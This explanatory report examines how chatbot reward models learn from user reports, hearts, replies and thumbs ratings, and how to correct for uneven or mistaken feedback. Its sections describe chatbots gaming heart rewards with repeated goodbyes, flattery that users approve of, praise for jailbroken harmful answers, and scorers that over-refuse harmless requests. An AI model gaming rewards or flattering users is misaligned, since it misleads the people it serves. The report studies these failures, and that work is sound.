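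Just as several residents might report the same fallen tree, several users might report the same faulty answer if a chatbot gives many people nearly the same answer to a common question. Unlike the city, the company knows how many people received the answer, so it could count reports per recipient rather than per day. Suppose that 10,000 more people receive a faulty answer after the first report and 200 of them report it, a reporting rate of 2%. If users are equally likely to report other errors of this kind, and act independently, an error that reaches one person has a 98% chance of going unreported, and an error that reaches 50 people has a 36% chance (0.98^50).

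Mistaken reports would cause problems for both methods. The flood model assumes that every tract with a report has flooded, and the parks department sends inspectors to look at the trees. But many users may report the same justified refusal, and a model that trusted these reports would also raise the estimated risk of similar refusals. Someone would have to check at least one answer in each group, which requires a few safety labels.

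Private, one-off conversations are harder still. Liu and colleagues say their method does not easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in a flat, because the people who might report them are likely to talk to each other. A chatbot's answer to a detailed personal question may have only one reader, in which case a second independent report is impossible. Similar conversations could still help if they contain the same error, but not if the harm depends on that person's circumstances, such as an illness mentioned earlier in the chat.

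Neither method can find a harm that no user recognises, because the company receives the same reports as it would if there were no harm. If a chatbot flatters thousands of people into bad decisions and they all like its answers, nobody files the first report that one method needs to start its count, or the neighbouring reports that the other uses to estimate unreported harm.

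## Meta AI's heart reactions and WildChat replies: scores learned from chatbot users

Few chatbot users file reports, but some react to an answer with a heart or a thumb. Others praise or criticise it in their next message, which researchers call implicit feedback. Meta has trained a model to predict hearts, and researchers at Tsinghua University have trained one on users' replies. Both groups found that users often react badly when a chatbot refuses a request, even if the refusal is justified. A scorer that learns from these reactions can therefore give low scores to safe answers.

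### Predicting hearts

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can hold a finger on a response and choose a heart, and about 0.1% of responses get one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict these hearts. They chose hearts over thumbs-up because hearts were more closely associated with people coming back. When a new user's share of hearted responses on the first day was ten percentage points higher, their odds of still using the chatbot in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for the same difference in thumbs-up. This is only a correlation, and people who already like the chatbot may give more hearts.

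Han and colleagues trained the model on one million responses, 100,000 of which had a heart. The input also included the user's prompt and up to ten earlier turns of the conversation. They started from an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 language model and replaced the layer that predicts the next word with one that outputs the probability of a heart.

A heart is the opposite of a report, but the learning problem is much the same because a response without a heart is unlabelled. Raising the share of hearts in the data from 0.1% to 10% gives the model more to learn from, but it also makes the scores too high, since the odds of a heart rise from 1:999 to 1:9, a factor of 111. If Meta picked the examples of each kind at random, a score of 50% corresponds to a real chance of about 0.9%, and the order of the responses stays the same.

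The scorer predicted hearts well, with an AUC of 0.85 for separating responses with hearts from those without, on 5,000 conversations from after the training data ended. Han and colleagues also had ten versions of the chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each version's average score with how much it had changed the rate of hearts in live use. The correlation was 0.95, so Meta can estimate before a release whether users will give the new version more or fewer hearts.

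Neither test measures harm or even accuracy. Users mostly gave hearts to encouraging messages, friendly goodbyes and facts they believed were correct. Han and colleagues found that the scorer was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style.

They also checked whether a scorer can learn from ratings of unrelated conversations. Reward models usually learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, which makes it easier to see what distinguishes a good answer from a bad one. The researchers took a public dataset of such pairs, kept one answer from each and labelled it good or bad. A model trained on these single answers was only 3% less accurate at choosing between two answers than one trained on the pairs. This is encouraging for learning from reports, which also come one at a time. But annotators had judged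 every pair in that dataset, so the experiment didn't test learning from real users, who choose what to rate.

### Training a chatbot to earn hearts

Han and colleagues then used the scorer to train a larger Llama 3 model, with 70 billion parameters. The model wrote four responses to each prompt, and three reward models scored them for helpfulness, safety and hearts. Training then made responses like the one with the highest weighted score more likely. The weights on helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3, while the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, which produced three chatbots. In a live test, Meta randomly assigned each user to one of them, and each chatbot answered at least a million prompts.

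| Weight on hearts | Hearts, compared with no weight | Helpfulness score | Unsafe answers in a safety test | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The smaller gain is about 97 extra hearts per million responses, with a 95% interval from 7 to 187. The true uncertainty is probably greater, because the calculation treats all responses as independent and one user may give many hearts. The larger gain, 280 extra hearts per million, is much larger than chance would explain.

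The chatbots earned some of the extra hearts by making conversations worse. Users often give a heart when a pleasant chat is ending, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to have one. Both chatbots trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the one that was not. In one example, the chatbot answered a greeting by telling the user how nice it had been to chat. The version with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye turn after turn when a user's messages were unclear. The correlation of 0.95 did not reflect these problems because it came from chatbots that Meta had not trained to earn hearts.

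Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where a chatbot's influence can also be risky. In their study of Claude, Sharma and colleagues found that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least a moderate potential to distort the user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

### Why safety needed a separate model

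Han and colleagues found that the heart scorer sometimes gave low scores to justified refusals, because users rarely react warmly to a refusal. They also found that heart scores usually rose with helpfulness scores but tended to be lower when safety scores were higher.

The increase in unsafe answers from 11.4% to almost 13% is weaker evidence. The rate did not rise further when the weight on hearts tripled, and a difference of 1.4 points could be chance if the test set was small. Han and colleagues also point out that effort spent on earning hearts leaves less for improving safety. Safety could have suffered for that reason even if the heart scorer had scored safe and unsafe answers equally.

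They tried to solve the problem by using a small safety classifier to filter out examples in which the feedback worked against safety. This reduced the bias only marginally, and they went back to largely unfiltered data. They do not explain why the filter failed. One likely reason is that it removed harmful answers that got a heart but kept refusals that got none, and much of the bias comes from those refusals.

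Suppose users make 100,000 dangerous requests. The chatbot refuses 90,000 of them and gets 9 hearts, a rate of 0.01%. It complies with the other 10,000 and gets 10 hearts, a rate of 0.1%, which is also the rate for ordinary answers. Even if a perfect filter deleted all 10,000 harmful answers, the scorer would still learn that refusals get hearts a tenth as often as ordinary answers. Since a harmful answer can look much like an ordinary helpful one, the scorer would probably still rank it above a refusal. Deleting the refusals as well would leave no information about how to respond to a dangerous request. To learn that refusing is better, the scorer needs examples of refusals that someone has judged better, and users rarely provide them.

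Expert annotators compared responses to prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, and Meta's safety model learned to prefer the responses they judged safer. During the chatbot's training, each reward model scored responses to its own set of prompts, so the heart score could not directly outweigh the safety score on dangerous prompts.

The prompts for the heart scorer came from ordinary users, and the safety model did not directly score the responses to them. If someone wrote that they were giving up their medication and the chatbot congratulated them, the response would be scored only on how likely it was to receive a heart. The safety model would help only if what the chatbot had learned from the dangerous prompts carried over to this one.

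### Learning from what users write next

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) trained a scorer on what users wrote after reading an answer. The messages came from WildChat, a public collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT models in return for sharing their chats. The researchers first had an AI model classify 10,000 follow-up messages. About 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive.

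They then sorted messages from the full dataset into five categories, with instructions to choose "unclear" unless there was strong evidence for another.

| Example of a user's next message | Category | Training label |
|---|---|---|
| "You didn't answer my question." | Rejection | 1 |
| "This code doesn't run." | Correction | 2 |
| "Okay, next question." | Unclear | Left out |
| "Great point! What about the dynamic case?" | Positive engagement | 3 |
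| "Thanks, this solves it." | Satisfaction | 4 |

Because praise was rare, Peng and colleagues looked for more of it among the unclear messages. When a user replied unclearly to one answer but praised another at most two turns away in the same conversation, they assumed that the user had liked both. In a check of 20 cases, 90% supported this assumption. The step added about 12,000 positive examples, and the final dataset had 186,000 answers labeled from 1 to 4.

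Leaving out the unclear messages avoids one problem with hearts, since an answer does not count as worse just because the user said nothing about it. But the scorer learns nothing from a harmful answer that the user accepted without comment. Unlike ImplicitRM and CausalRM, Peng and colleagues' method does not estimate how likely each user was to comment.

Some of WildReward's labels do not come from users. When a message was unclear, the instructions allowed the AI model to judge the answer directly, counting a good one as positive and a misleading, wrong or unsafe one as rejected. WildReward is therefore not a pure test of what a scorer can learn from users.

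The four labels have an order, but the steps between them may not be equal. A correction may be only slightly better than a rejection, while praise may be much better than either. Peng and colleagues use ordinal regression, which turns the label into three yes-or-no questions: is it above 1, above 2, above 3? The model estimates a probability for each, and training penalises it for confident wrong answers. The score is

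score = 1 + P(label above 1) + P(label above 2) + P(label above 3)

If the three probabilities are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 2.7, which is the average label implied by those probabilities. The scores are meant to be comparable between conversations, so a company could apply one cut-off to all of them. Scores from reward models trained on pairs of answers are often less comparable, because those models only learn which of two answers to the same prompt is better.

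On general tests, the results were mixed but good for a scorer trained without annotated pairs. Peng and colleagues compared a version with 8 billion parameters with eight conventional reward models, some almost nine times as large. It came first on the hardest part of RM-Bench, a test of whether a scorer rates a correct answer above a wrong one written in an attractive style. It chose correctly in 69.7% of cases, compared with 62.8% for the best conventional model. On another test, RewardBench, it scored 86.0% and beat only one of the eight. Training on data from many users also worked better than training on the same amount of data from a tenth as many.

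Peng and colleagues used the scorer to train a small Llama model, and the model's average score over six benchmarks rose from 58.1 to 62.6. The benchmarks covered mathematics, knowledge, following instructions and open-ended writing, but not safety.

### Complaints about justified refusals

Peng and colleagues noticed that some of the complaints in WildChat came from users whose dangerous requests the chatbot had rightly refused. They had an AI model check, for each piece of negative feedback, whether the chatbot had refused and, if so, whether the request was harmful. They corrected about 572 examples this way, or 0.3% of the dataset.

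To measure the effect, they retrained the smaller, 4-billion-parameter scorer without this check, without the recovered praise, and without either. Two parts of RM-Bench test safety. One contains dangerous requests, where the scorer should prefer a refusal, and the other contains harmless requests, where it should prefer a helpful answer. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Training data | Prefers refusing dangerous requests | Prefers answering harmless requests |
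|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.4% | 72.0% |
| Without the check on refusals | 28.5% | 97.0% |
| Without the recovered praise | 68.3% | 77.5% |
| Without either | 39.7% | 95.5% |

Without the check, the scorer rated the wrong response to a dangerous request higher 71.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. It had learned to give low scores to refusals of any kind, which also explains its almost perfect result on harmless requests. The check corrected this, but the scorer trained on the complete data wrongly rated a refusal higher for 28% of the harmless requests.

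The few corrections probably had such a large effect because refusals are rare in WildChat, and much of what the scorer learned about refusals came from these examples. The exact figures may depend partly on chance. For instance, removing both steps oddly hurt the first result less than removing the check alone.

The check is a form of safety labelling, although an AI model supplied the labels. It also covers only negative feedback, so a harmful answer keeps the highest label if the user thanks the chatbot for it.

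### Praise for harmful answers

Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found praise of this kind in WildChat and in LMSYS, a collection of conversations from a site where people try out and compare chatbots. From each collection they took 1,000 prompts whose answers users had praised, 1,000 whose answers users had criticised and 1,000 chosen at random. They rated all the prompts with an automated toxicity detector. In both collections, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than the others.

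The researchers read some of these conversations and found that users tended to praise the chatbot for not refusing an improper request. Many of the praised prompts in LMSYS were attempts at jailbreaking, which means getting a chatbot to ignore its safety rules, and the users were encouraging it to go further. These users knew what they were getting, unlike a patient who is grateful for bad medical advice, but in both cases a scorer trained on the praise would count a harmful answer as a good one.

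The size of the effect is uncertain because Liu and colleagues used an AI model to find the feedback. When they tested the model on 109 conversations they had annotated by hand, it detected only 36% of the messages containing feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out contained none.

Refusals made up about 2.5% of responses in LMSYS and less than 1% in WildChat, and they were about as common among criticised answers as among praised ones. Most criticism was therefore about poor answers, which is consistent with the small number of corrections that Peng and colleagues made. Liu and colleagues trained two small chatbots, Vicuna and Mistral, to imitate praised answers and avoid criticised ones, but the results were still mixed. Vicuna fell from 26.0 to 21.3 on a test with difficult questions when trained on the LMSYS data, and it did not improve on an easier test. Mistral improved on both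 tests when trained on WildChat.

Such data don't easily show whether users dislike refusals or whether people who make dangerous requests are harder to please. Because chatbots' responses are partly random, the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, compares what users do next in each case to isolate the effect of the refusal. Kireyev could measure this effect precisely for 13 combinations of model and dataset from WildChat and LMSYS. In seven, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect.

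A scorer that treated leaving as a sign of a bad answer would therefore learn to penalise refusals by many chatbots. It could also wrongly reward refusals by one version of GPT-3.5, whose users seemed more likely to continue after a refusal, although the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance. Kireyev attributes this pattern to users who tried the same request again.

Users' dislike of refusals depends partly on how the chatbot refuses. *Let Them Down Easy!* found that people preferred partial answers to other ways of refusing, while reward models often ranked partial answers last. In an experiment reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026), explanations made people more satisfied with refusals, at least when refusals were infrequent. User feedback could therefore help a company write better refusals. But participants in that experiment were more satisfied with made-up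 answers than with refusals, so their satisfaction is a poor guide to when a chatbot should refuse.

### The closest thing to a direct test

No published study appears to have trained a scorer only on reports of AI outputs and tested it against expert safety labels, so the evidence for chatbots remains indirect. The closest experiment is in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (Xu, Ju and colleagues, 2023), which used BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta opened to the American public in 2022. Users could give each message a thumbs up or down, and could choose a reason for a thumbs-down.

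Xu and colleagues trained one scorer on 94,428 of these thumbs ratings and others on different data. They tested the scorers on BlenderBot conversations that three crowdworkers had unanimously judged good or bad, and on a separate set of messages labeled safe or unsafe.

| Training data | Accuracy, good or bad | Accuracy, safe or unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Users' thumbs | 80.7% | 79.4% |
| Users' thumbs, without unreliable users | 82.0% | 79.7% |
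| Crowdworkers' labels | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| Crowdworkers' labels, users' thumbs and safety data | 87.5% | 98.2% |

The crowdworkers' labels worked better even though there were only about 23,000 of them, a quarter of the number of thumbs ratings. The 98.2% is somewhat inflated because the added safety data included examples from the same collection as the safety test.

The scorer's 79.4% accuracy may be lower than that of a rule that calls every message safe. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (Ju, Xu and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 10% of the messages in that collection are unsafe. If the test had the same proportion and counted every message equally, such a rule would have been right 90% of the time. The scorer may still have ranked messages well but had a badly placed cut-off. Xu and colleagues give only its accuracy, not an AUC, so we can't tell.

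The thumbs contained little information about safety. Users gave "inappropriate" as the reason for fewer than one in twenty thumbs-downs, and most of the rest were for messages that made no sense or were off topic. Users flagged 0.1% of BlenderBot's messages as inappropriate, while crowdworkers judged 1.1% to be inappropriate. The crowdworkers also saw nothing wrong with 46% of the messages users flagged. Even if the other 54% were all inappropriate, users correctly flagged only about 5% of the inappropriate messages, though they may have reported some for another reason.

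To remove unreliable users, Xu and colleagues trained models on part of the feedback, used them to predict the rest and discarded users who disagreed with the predictions too often. This helped only a little. Ju and colleagues had tested several such methods on simulated users, half of whom gave misleading feedback. When those users reversed most of their labels, the best method cut the classifier's error rate from 31% to 12%. But when they wrote only harmful messages and marked them all as safe, the same method raised the error rate from 21% to 28%, probably because the models had learned to accept the harmful messages and the method therefore treated the wrong users as unreliable. Users who consistently praise a chatbot for harmful answers could cause a similar problem.

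Xu and colleagues also trained a small version of BlenderBot with the scorer that had learned from all the data, including safety labels. Its conversation improved but its safety did not, and in the most hostile conversations the share of safe replies fell from 64.2% to 59.8%. The researchers suspected that the scorer reflected too many things besides safety, and that some of the messages it rated highly were unsafe. They then added examples in which the chatbot politely changed the subject when a conversation became unsafe, and others that discouraged it from changing the subject when the conversation was harmless. The share of safe replies rose to 99.6%, and the conversation scores stayed about as good as before.

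## ImplicitRM and CausalRM: correcting for uneven feedback

People may copy a chatbot's good answer to a factual question into a document, but they rarely copy anything from a chat about their day, even if they enjoy it. A scorer that learned from copying would therefore underrate friendly conversation. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to introduce ImplicitRM, a method for training reward models when users respond to some kinds of answer far more than others. *CausalRM* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2026), by much of the same team, describes a method that also corrects for mistaken feedback.

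Reports of harm are uneven too. The chance that a user reports an output x has the same form as the chance that a user copies it, with "harmful" in place of "liked". It equals e(x) × P(harmful | x), where e(x) is the chance that a user reports x if it is harmful. A company that knew e(x) for every output could correct for this unevenness.

### Giving rare reports more weight

The standard correction is inverse weighting, which counts each piece of feedback more heavily the less likely users were to give it. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, explain how it works for services that predict which films or products people will like. Three of them later worked on CausalRM. Users choose what to rate, so the rated items are not typical. The corrected estimate of a model's average penalty is

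average penalty = (1/N) × sum of (o × ℓ / p)

N is the number of items, rated or not. For each item, o is 1 if the user rated it and 0 if not, ℓ is the penalty for the model's error on it, and p is the probability that the user would rate it, known as the propensity. Since o equals 1 with probability p, o/p averages 1, so each item counts once on average. This holds only if p is correct and nonzero for every item.

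CausalRM weights chatbot feedback in the same way, because people mostly respond to answers they feel strongly about.

With reports, the company also has to decide what to do with unreported outputs, which have no rating at all. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (2018) brought propensities into positive-unlabelled learning. If the reporting rates are known and users never report harmless outputs, the corrected risk is

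risk = (1/N) × [sum over reported outputs of (H/e − (1/e − 1) × S) + sum over unreported outputs of S]

H is the penalty on an output when it is treated as harmful, S is the penalty when it is treated as harmless, and e is the output's reporting rate. If e is 1%, each report stands for 100 harmful outputs, 99 of which go unreported and are wrongly counted as harmless. For each report, the formula therefore adds 100H and subtracts 99S. The unbiased risk of Kiryo and colleagues uses the same subtraction, but here each output has its own weight.

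Suppose a chatbot gives 10,000 insulting answers and 10,000 answers with dangerous medical advice, and users report 10% of the insults and 1% of the advice. Without weights, a scorer would learn from ten times as many examples of insults as of dangerous advice. Weighting each reported insult by 10 and each reported piece of advice by 100 makes the two harms count equally. The last two rows of the table show what happens if users report the advice even less often.

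| Harm | Reporting rate | Expected reports | Weight of each report | Average estimate of the total | Standard deviation of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insults | 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 10,000 | 300 |
| Dangerous advice | 1% | 100 | 100 | 10,000 | 995 |
| Dangerous advice | 0.01% | 1 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Dangerous advice | 0% | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |

At a reporting rate of 0.01%, the estimate is still right on average, but the company has only one set of reports. The chance that nobody reports the advice, which makes the estimate zero, is 37%. The chance of exactly one report, which gives the right total, is also 37%. In the remaining 26% of cases, there are two or more reports and the estimate is at least 20,000.

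The company could make the estimate steadier by capping the weights at 100, but a single report would then stand for 100 dangerous answers instead of 10,000, and most of the bias would return. Li, Zheng and colleagues derive an upper limit on a trained model's error that includes the factor 1 + 2/C, where C is the smallest propensity the method uses. This factor is 21 for a propensity of 10%, 201 for 1% and 20,001 for 0.01%.

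If users never report dangerous advice, there are no reports of it to weight. Its estimated harm is always zero, so the estimate looks stable, and collecting more reports will not change it.

A wrong reporting rate distorts the weights just as it distorts an estimate of the harmful share, and more data will not remove the error. One response is to use a range of rates instead of a single one. If the rate is between 0.5% and 2%, each report stands for between 50 and 200 harmful answers. *Addressing Correlated Latent Exogenous Variables in Debiased Recommender Systems* (2025) describes a method that limits how wrong the propensities (here, the reporting rates) might be and trains the model against the worst case within those limits, though someone still has to choose them.

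### Adding a guess for every answer

Doubly robust estimation combines inverse weighting with a second model that guesses the penalty for every item, including those without feedback. The ratings that do arrive serve to correct the guesses:

average penalty = (1/N) × sum of [g + o × (ℓ − g) / p]

Here g is the guess, and the other symbols are as before. Suppose users rate 100 of 1,000 answers, the true average penalty is 0.30, and the second model guesses 0.25 for each answer. Among the rated answers, the guesses are 0.05 too low on average. With the correct propensity of 10%, the formula adds the full 0.05 to the guess and gives 0.30.

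If the company wrongly believes the propensity is 20%, inverse weighting alone gives 0.15, half the true value. The doubly robust estimate is 0.275, because the wrong propensity affects only the correction. If the guesses were exactly right, the estimate would be 0.30 whatever propensity the company used.

Li, Zheng and colleagues prove that a version of this estimate that also allows for mistaken ratings is unbiased if either all the propensities or all the guesses are correct. The proof assumes that every propensity the method uses is above zero and that the company knows how often users give mistaken ratings. In practice, both the propensities and the guesses will be somewhat wrong. With one propensity for all answers, as in this example, the remaining error is the average error in the guesses multiplied by the relative error in the propensity, so it is small if either error is small.

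When nobody reports a kind of harm, o is always zero and the estimate is just g, the model's guess. The model learned from outputs with feedback, so its guess about an unreported kind of harm is an extrapolation, and there are no reports to correct it.

### Correcting mistaken feedback

Some users press the wrong button, and others rate carelessly. If the company knows how often this happens, it can adjust the penalties so that the mistakes cancel out on average. Let m be the chance that a user who likes an answer gives it a thumbs-down, and f the chance that a user who dislikes it gives it a thumbs-up. L is the penalty when the answer is treated as liked, and D the penalty when it is treated as disliked. Li, Zheng and colleagues use

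penalty after a thumbs-up = [(1 − f) × L − m × D] / (1 − m − f)

penalty after a thumbs-down = [(1 − m) × D − f × L] / (1 − m − f)

Suppose m is 20%, f is 10%, L is 0.2 and D is 1.6. The adjusted penalty is −0.2 after a thumbs-up and 1.8 after a thumbs-down. Of ten users who like the answer, eight give a thumbs-up and two give a thumbs-down, so the average penalty is (8 × −0.2 + 2 × 1.8) / 10 = 0.2, the same as for ten correct ratings.

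To estimate m and f, the researchers assume that users are certain to like at least one item and to dislike at least one other. The highest predicted chance of positive feedback is then 1 − m, and the lowest is f. Elkan and Noto considered using the highest score in a similar way to estimate the reporting rate, and this version is just as sensitive to noise in a single prediction.

Li, Zheng and colleagues tested the correction on film ratings, to which they added mistakes at the rates in the example. They measured how far each method's estimate of a model's average penalty was from the truth. In one of six tests, the ordinary doubly robust estimate was off by 10.6%. Correcting for mistakes reduced this to 5.6% with estimated values of m and f, and to 0.9% with the true values. The other five tests showed a similar pattern. Much of the benefit therefore depended on knowing the error rates,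 which a company usually has to guess.

CausalRM also models how mistakes in the feedback arise and adjusts the penalties to match those for error-free feedback. But mistakes are more common for some answers than for others. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gives the example of a user who asks to move a meeting to 10 AM. Nearly everyone will reject an answer that moves it to 2 PM, but people may disagree about whether practical help is better than sympathy.

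Pan and colleagues acknowledge that such varying error rates generally cannot be worked out from noisy feedback alone, so their method adds a few carefully checked labels. One model predicts both error rates for each answer and uses them to reconstruct what users really thought. Training adjusts the predicted rates until the reconstructed opinions resemble the checked labels on similar answers. Their proof that the adjusted penalties are unbiased assumes that the error rates are exactly right and that m + f is below 1 for every answer.

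That last condition can fail when users like harmful answers. Suppose a company treats thumbs ratings as noisy safety labels, and users give a thumbs-down to 10% of safe answers about medication and a thumbs-up to 95% of unsafe answers that flatter them. Then m + f is 1.05, and a thumbs-up is slightly more likely for an unsafe answer than for a safe one. The company would then have to treat a thumbs-up on such answers as evidence that they are unsafe, and it could learn to do this only from safety labels.

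### Splitting the uncopied answers into groups

Copying is harder to correct than thumbs ratings because users have no way to report that they didn't like an answer enough to copy it. ImplicitRM uses two small neural networks. One estimates a, the probability that the user likes an answer, and the other estimates t, the probability that the user would act on liking it. A copy requires both, so its estimated probability is a × t.

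ImplicitRM assumes that users liked every answer they copied. For each uncopied answer, it estimates the probability that the answer belongs to each of three hidden groups. In an invented example, users like 80% of factual answers and 80% of friendly conversation, but they act on 90% of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the friendly conversation they like.

| What may lie behind an uncopied answer | Factual answer | Friendly conversation |
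|---|---|---|
| The user liked it but did not act | 29% | 79% |
| The user disliked it but would have copied a good one | 64% | 1% |
| The user disliked it and would not have copied anything | 7% | 20% |

The missing copy is evidence against the factual answer and says almost nothing about the conversation. Training uses these probabilities in place of the missing labels:

liking loss = −average of [w × log a + (1 − w) × log(1 − a)]

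action loss = −average of [v × log t + (1 − v) × log(1 − t)]

For a copied answer, w and v are both 1. For an uncopied one, w is the probability that the user liked it, a(1 − t)/(1 − at), and v is the probability that the user would have acted, t(1 − a)/(1 − at). The algorithm calculates w and v from its current estimates, holds w and v fixed while it adjusts the two networks, and then repeats.

Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that the liking loss is unbiased: on average, it equals the loss computed from everyone's true opinions. The theorem assumes that the estimated group probabilities are the true ones. The model behind it also assumes that a copy always means approval, and that liking and acting are unrelated among answers the networks cannot distinguish. The first assumption is by far the most demanding, because a company that knew the true probability that users liked each uncopied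 answer would already have most of what it wanted the scorer to find.

### Why the two probabilities are hard to separate

Copies, like reports, show only the product of the two probabilities. If users copy an answer 1% of the time, a could be 100% and t 1%, or the other way round.

ImplicitRM's formulas do not favour either explanation. Swapping a and t turns the liking loss into the action loss and vice versa. If the two networks started with identical weights, they would stay identical, and each would estimate 10% for this answer, because 10% × 10% = 1%. In practice the networks start with different random weights, but this does not push either of them to specialise in liking.

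*Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls this problem ill-defined without further assumptions. One sufficient assumption is that an anchor set exists at every reporting rate, so that some answers are unmistakably harmful even among those that users almost never report.

Another option is to assume a particular shape for both probabilities. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues, 2022) proves that the data can determine both if each follows a logistic curve, a standard S-shaped formula, with different parameters. But multiplying the two probabilities gives the same result in either order, so someone still has to decide which curve represents harm. There is also no particular reason to expect people's reactions to follow this formula. Three of these researchers later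 dropped the formula in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* (Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk, 2023), which estimates the two probabilities together while repeatedly guessing which unlabelled examples are positive. On 20 datasets, their method matched or beat the best existing methods that estimate propensities.

This problem does not arise in the same way for thumbs ratings, because the company can see whether a user rated an answer and can train an ordinary model to predict that. It cannot do the same for reports of harm, because nobody knows how many of the unreported outputs were harmful. To estimate the reporting rate, the company needs more information, such as the repeated reports used for New York's fallen trees, or safety labels on some unreported outputs.

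### What the experiments tested

Wang, Yang and colleagues simulated copying instead of using records of real copying, although six of the ten work for the Chinese social media company Xiaohongshu. They started with three public datasets of rated chatbot answers, using the helpfulness scores in NVIDIA's HelpSteer, the overall scores GPT-4 gave in UltraFeedback, and the annotations of harm severity in PKU-SafeRLHF. They split each set of scores at the median, treated the better half as liked, and hid some of the liked answers among the disliked ones.

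According to the appendix, the simulation hid liked answers at random, each with the same probability. If so, it satisfied the constant-reporting assumption. ImplicitRM is mainly meant to handle users who copy factual answers but not friendly conversation, and this procedure doesn't reproduce that difference.

ImplicitRM nevertheless predicted the hidden ratings better than 15 other methods, as measured by R², the share of the variation in those ratings that a method's scores explain. On the safety dataset, its R² was 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the best competitor and 0.55 for a simple model that treated every uncopied answer as disliked. On HelpSteer, the three figures were 0.31, 0.28 and 0.12. However, some other methods had a smaller average error on HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

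When the researchers stopped the action network from learning, R² on the safety dataset fell from 0.79 to 0.65. They took this as evidence that the chance of acting differs between answers. But a frozen network's average prediction may also be wrong, which would lower R² even if every liked answer had the same chance of being copied.

R² is also a poor test of ranking. Suppose users like half of the answers and copy half of the ones they like, and a scorer can tell perfectly which answers they like. A model that predicts copies would give liked answers 0.5 and disliked ones 0, for an R² of 0.50. Two identical ImplicitRM networks would give liked answers 0.71, the square root of 0.5, and R² would rise to 0.83. Both approaches rank the answers perfectly, so the higher R² would not improve a review queue. Wang, Yang and colleagues do not report an AUC.

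Their test of chatbot training is better evidence that the ranking improved. They used scorers trained on the safety dataset to train two small Qwen chatbots, with a method that compares each answer's score with the scores of other answers to the same prompt. Scores that are all too low by the same factor would therefore make little difference. Another AI model, DeepSeek-V3.2, then judged the chatbots' responses to three collections of harmful requests. These are the shares of responses it judged safe for the larger chatbot:

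| Scorer used in training | HarmBench | StrongReject | WildGuardMix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treats uncopied answers as disliked | 83.8% | 90.1% | 76.5% |
| Best of the other methods | 90.6% | 94.4% | 84.1% |
| ImplicitRM | 92.6% | 97.1% | 88.3% |

The order was the same for the smaller chatbot. The judge counted any refusal of a harmful request as safe, and Wang, Yang and colleagues report no test with harmless requests. Some of the gain could therefore come from refusing more often in general, as partly happened with WildReward after its check on refusals.

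The simulated users also had an advantage over real ones. On the safety dataset, they "liked" an answer because annotators had judged it less harmful. The experiment shows that a scorer can learn about safety from incomplete feedback when the people giving that feedback recognise and dislike harm.

CausalRM's gains were 49.2% on WildGuardMix and 32.7% on HarmBench. Wang, Pan and colleagues report results on the same three rated datasets. None of these consists of reports from a chatbot's users, so neither method appears to have been tested on real reports of harm. The simulated feedback for ImplicitRM was also plentiful. Even at the lowest rate tested, simulated users copied 10% of the answers they liked, whereas Meta AI's users gave a heart to about 0.1% of all responses. ImplicitRM's lead over the simple model was largest at that lowest rate, which is encouraging, but the simulated feedback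 was always correct.

### From satisfaction to harm

The corrections are most useful when users recognise a harm equally well and differ only in how easily they can report it. Suppose a chatbot insults people equally often on its website and in its phone app, but the app hides the report button in a menu. Users report 4% of insults on the website and 1% in the app. The company doesn't know these rates, but it can see that website users send four times as many reports per answer. If it correctly assumes that insults are equally common in both places, it can give each report from the app four times the weight.

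Inverse weighting estimates what the feedback would look like if every user gave some. This is the right target for measuring satisfaction, since users are the best judges of whether they are satisfied, but it may not be for recognising harm. If 10,000 patients received flattering but dangerous advice and all of them rated it, perhaps 9,000 would give a thumbs-up. A perfect correction for missing feedback would then produce an estimate of 90% approval, and a scorer trained on it would rate the advice highly. Likewise, if users dislike justified refusals, a perfectly corrected scorer will still give those refusals low scores.

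Recommender systems have a way to correct for missing feedback that would only partly work for harm reports. *Balancing Unobserved Confounding with a Few Unbiased Ratings in Debiased Recommendations* (2023) describes methods that use a small set of unbiased ratings to correct the estimated propensities, meaning how likely each user is to rate each item. A film service can collect unbiased ratings by asking people to rate randomly chosen films. A chatbot company could likewise ask users to rate random answers, which would reach people who can't find the report button or don't bother to use it. But a patient who believes the advice about ibuprofen and warfarin would still rate it highly, so pharmacists would have to provide the unbiased ratings for that harm.

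## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: harms that users approve of

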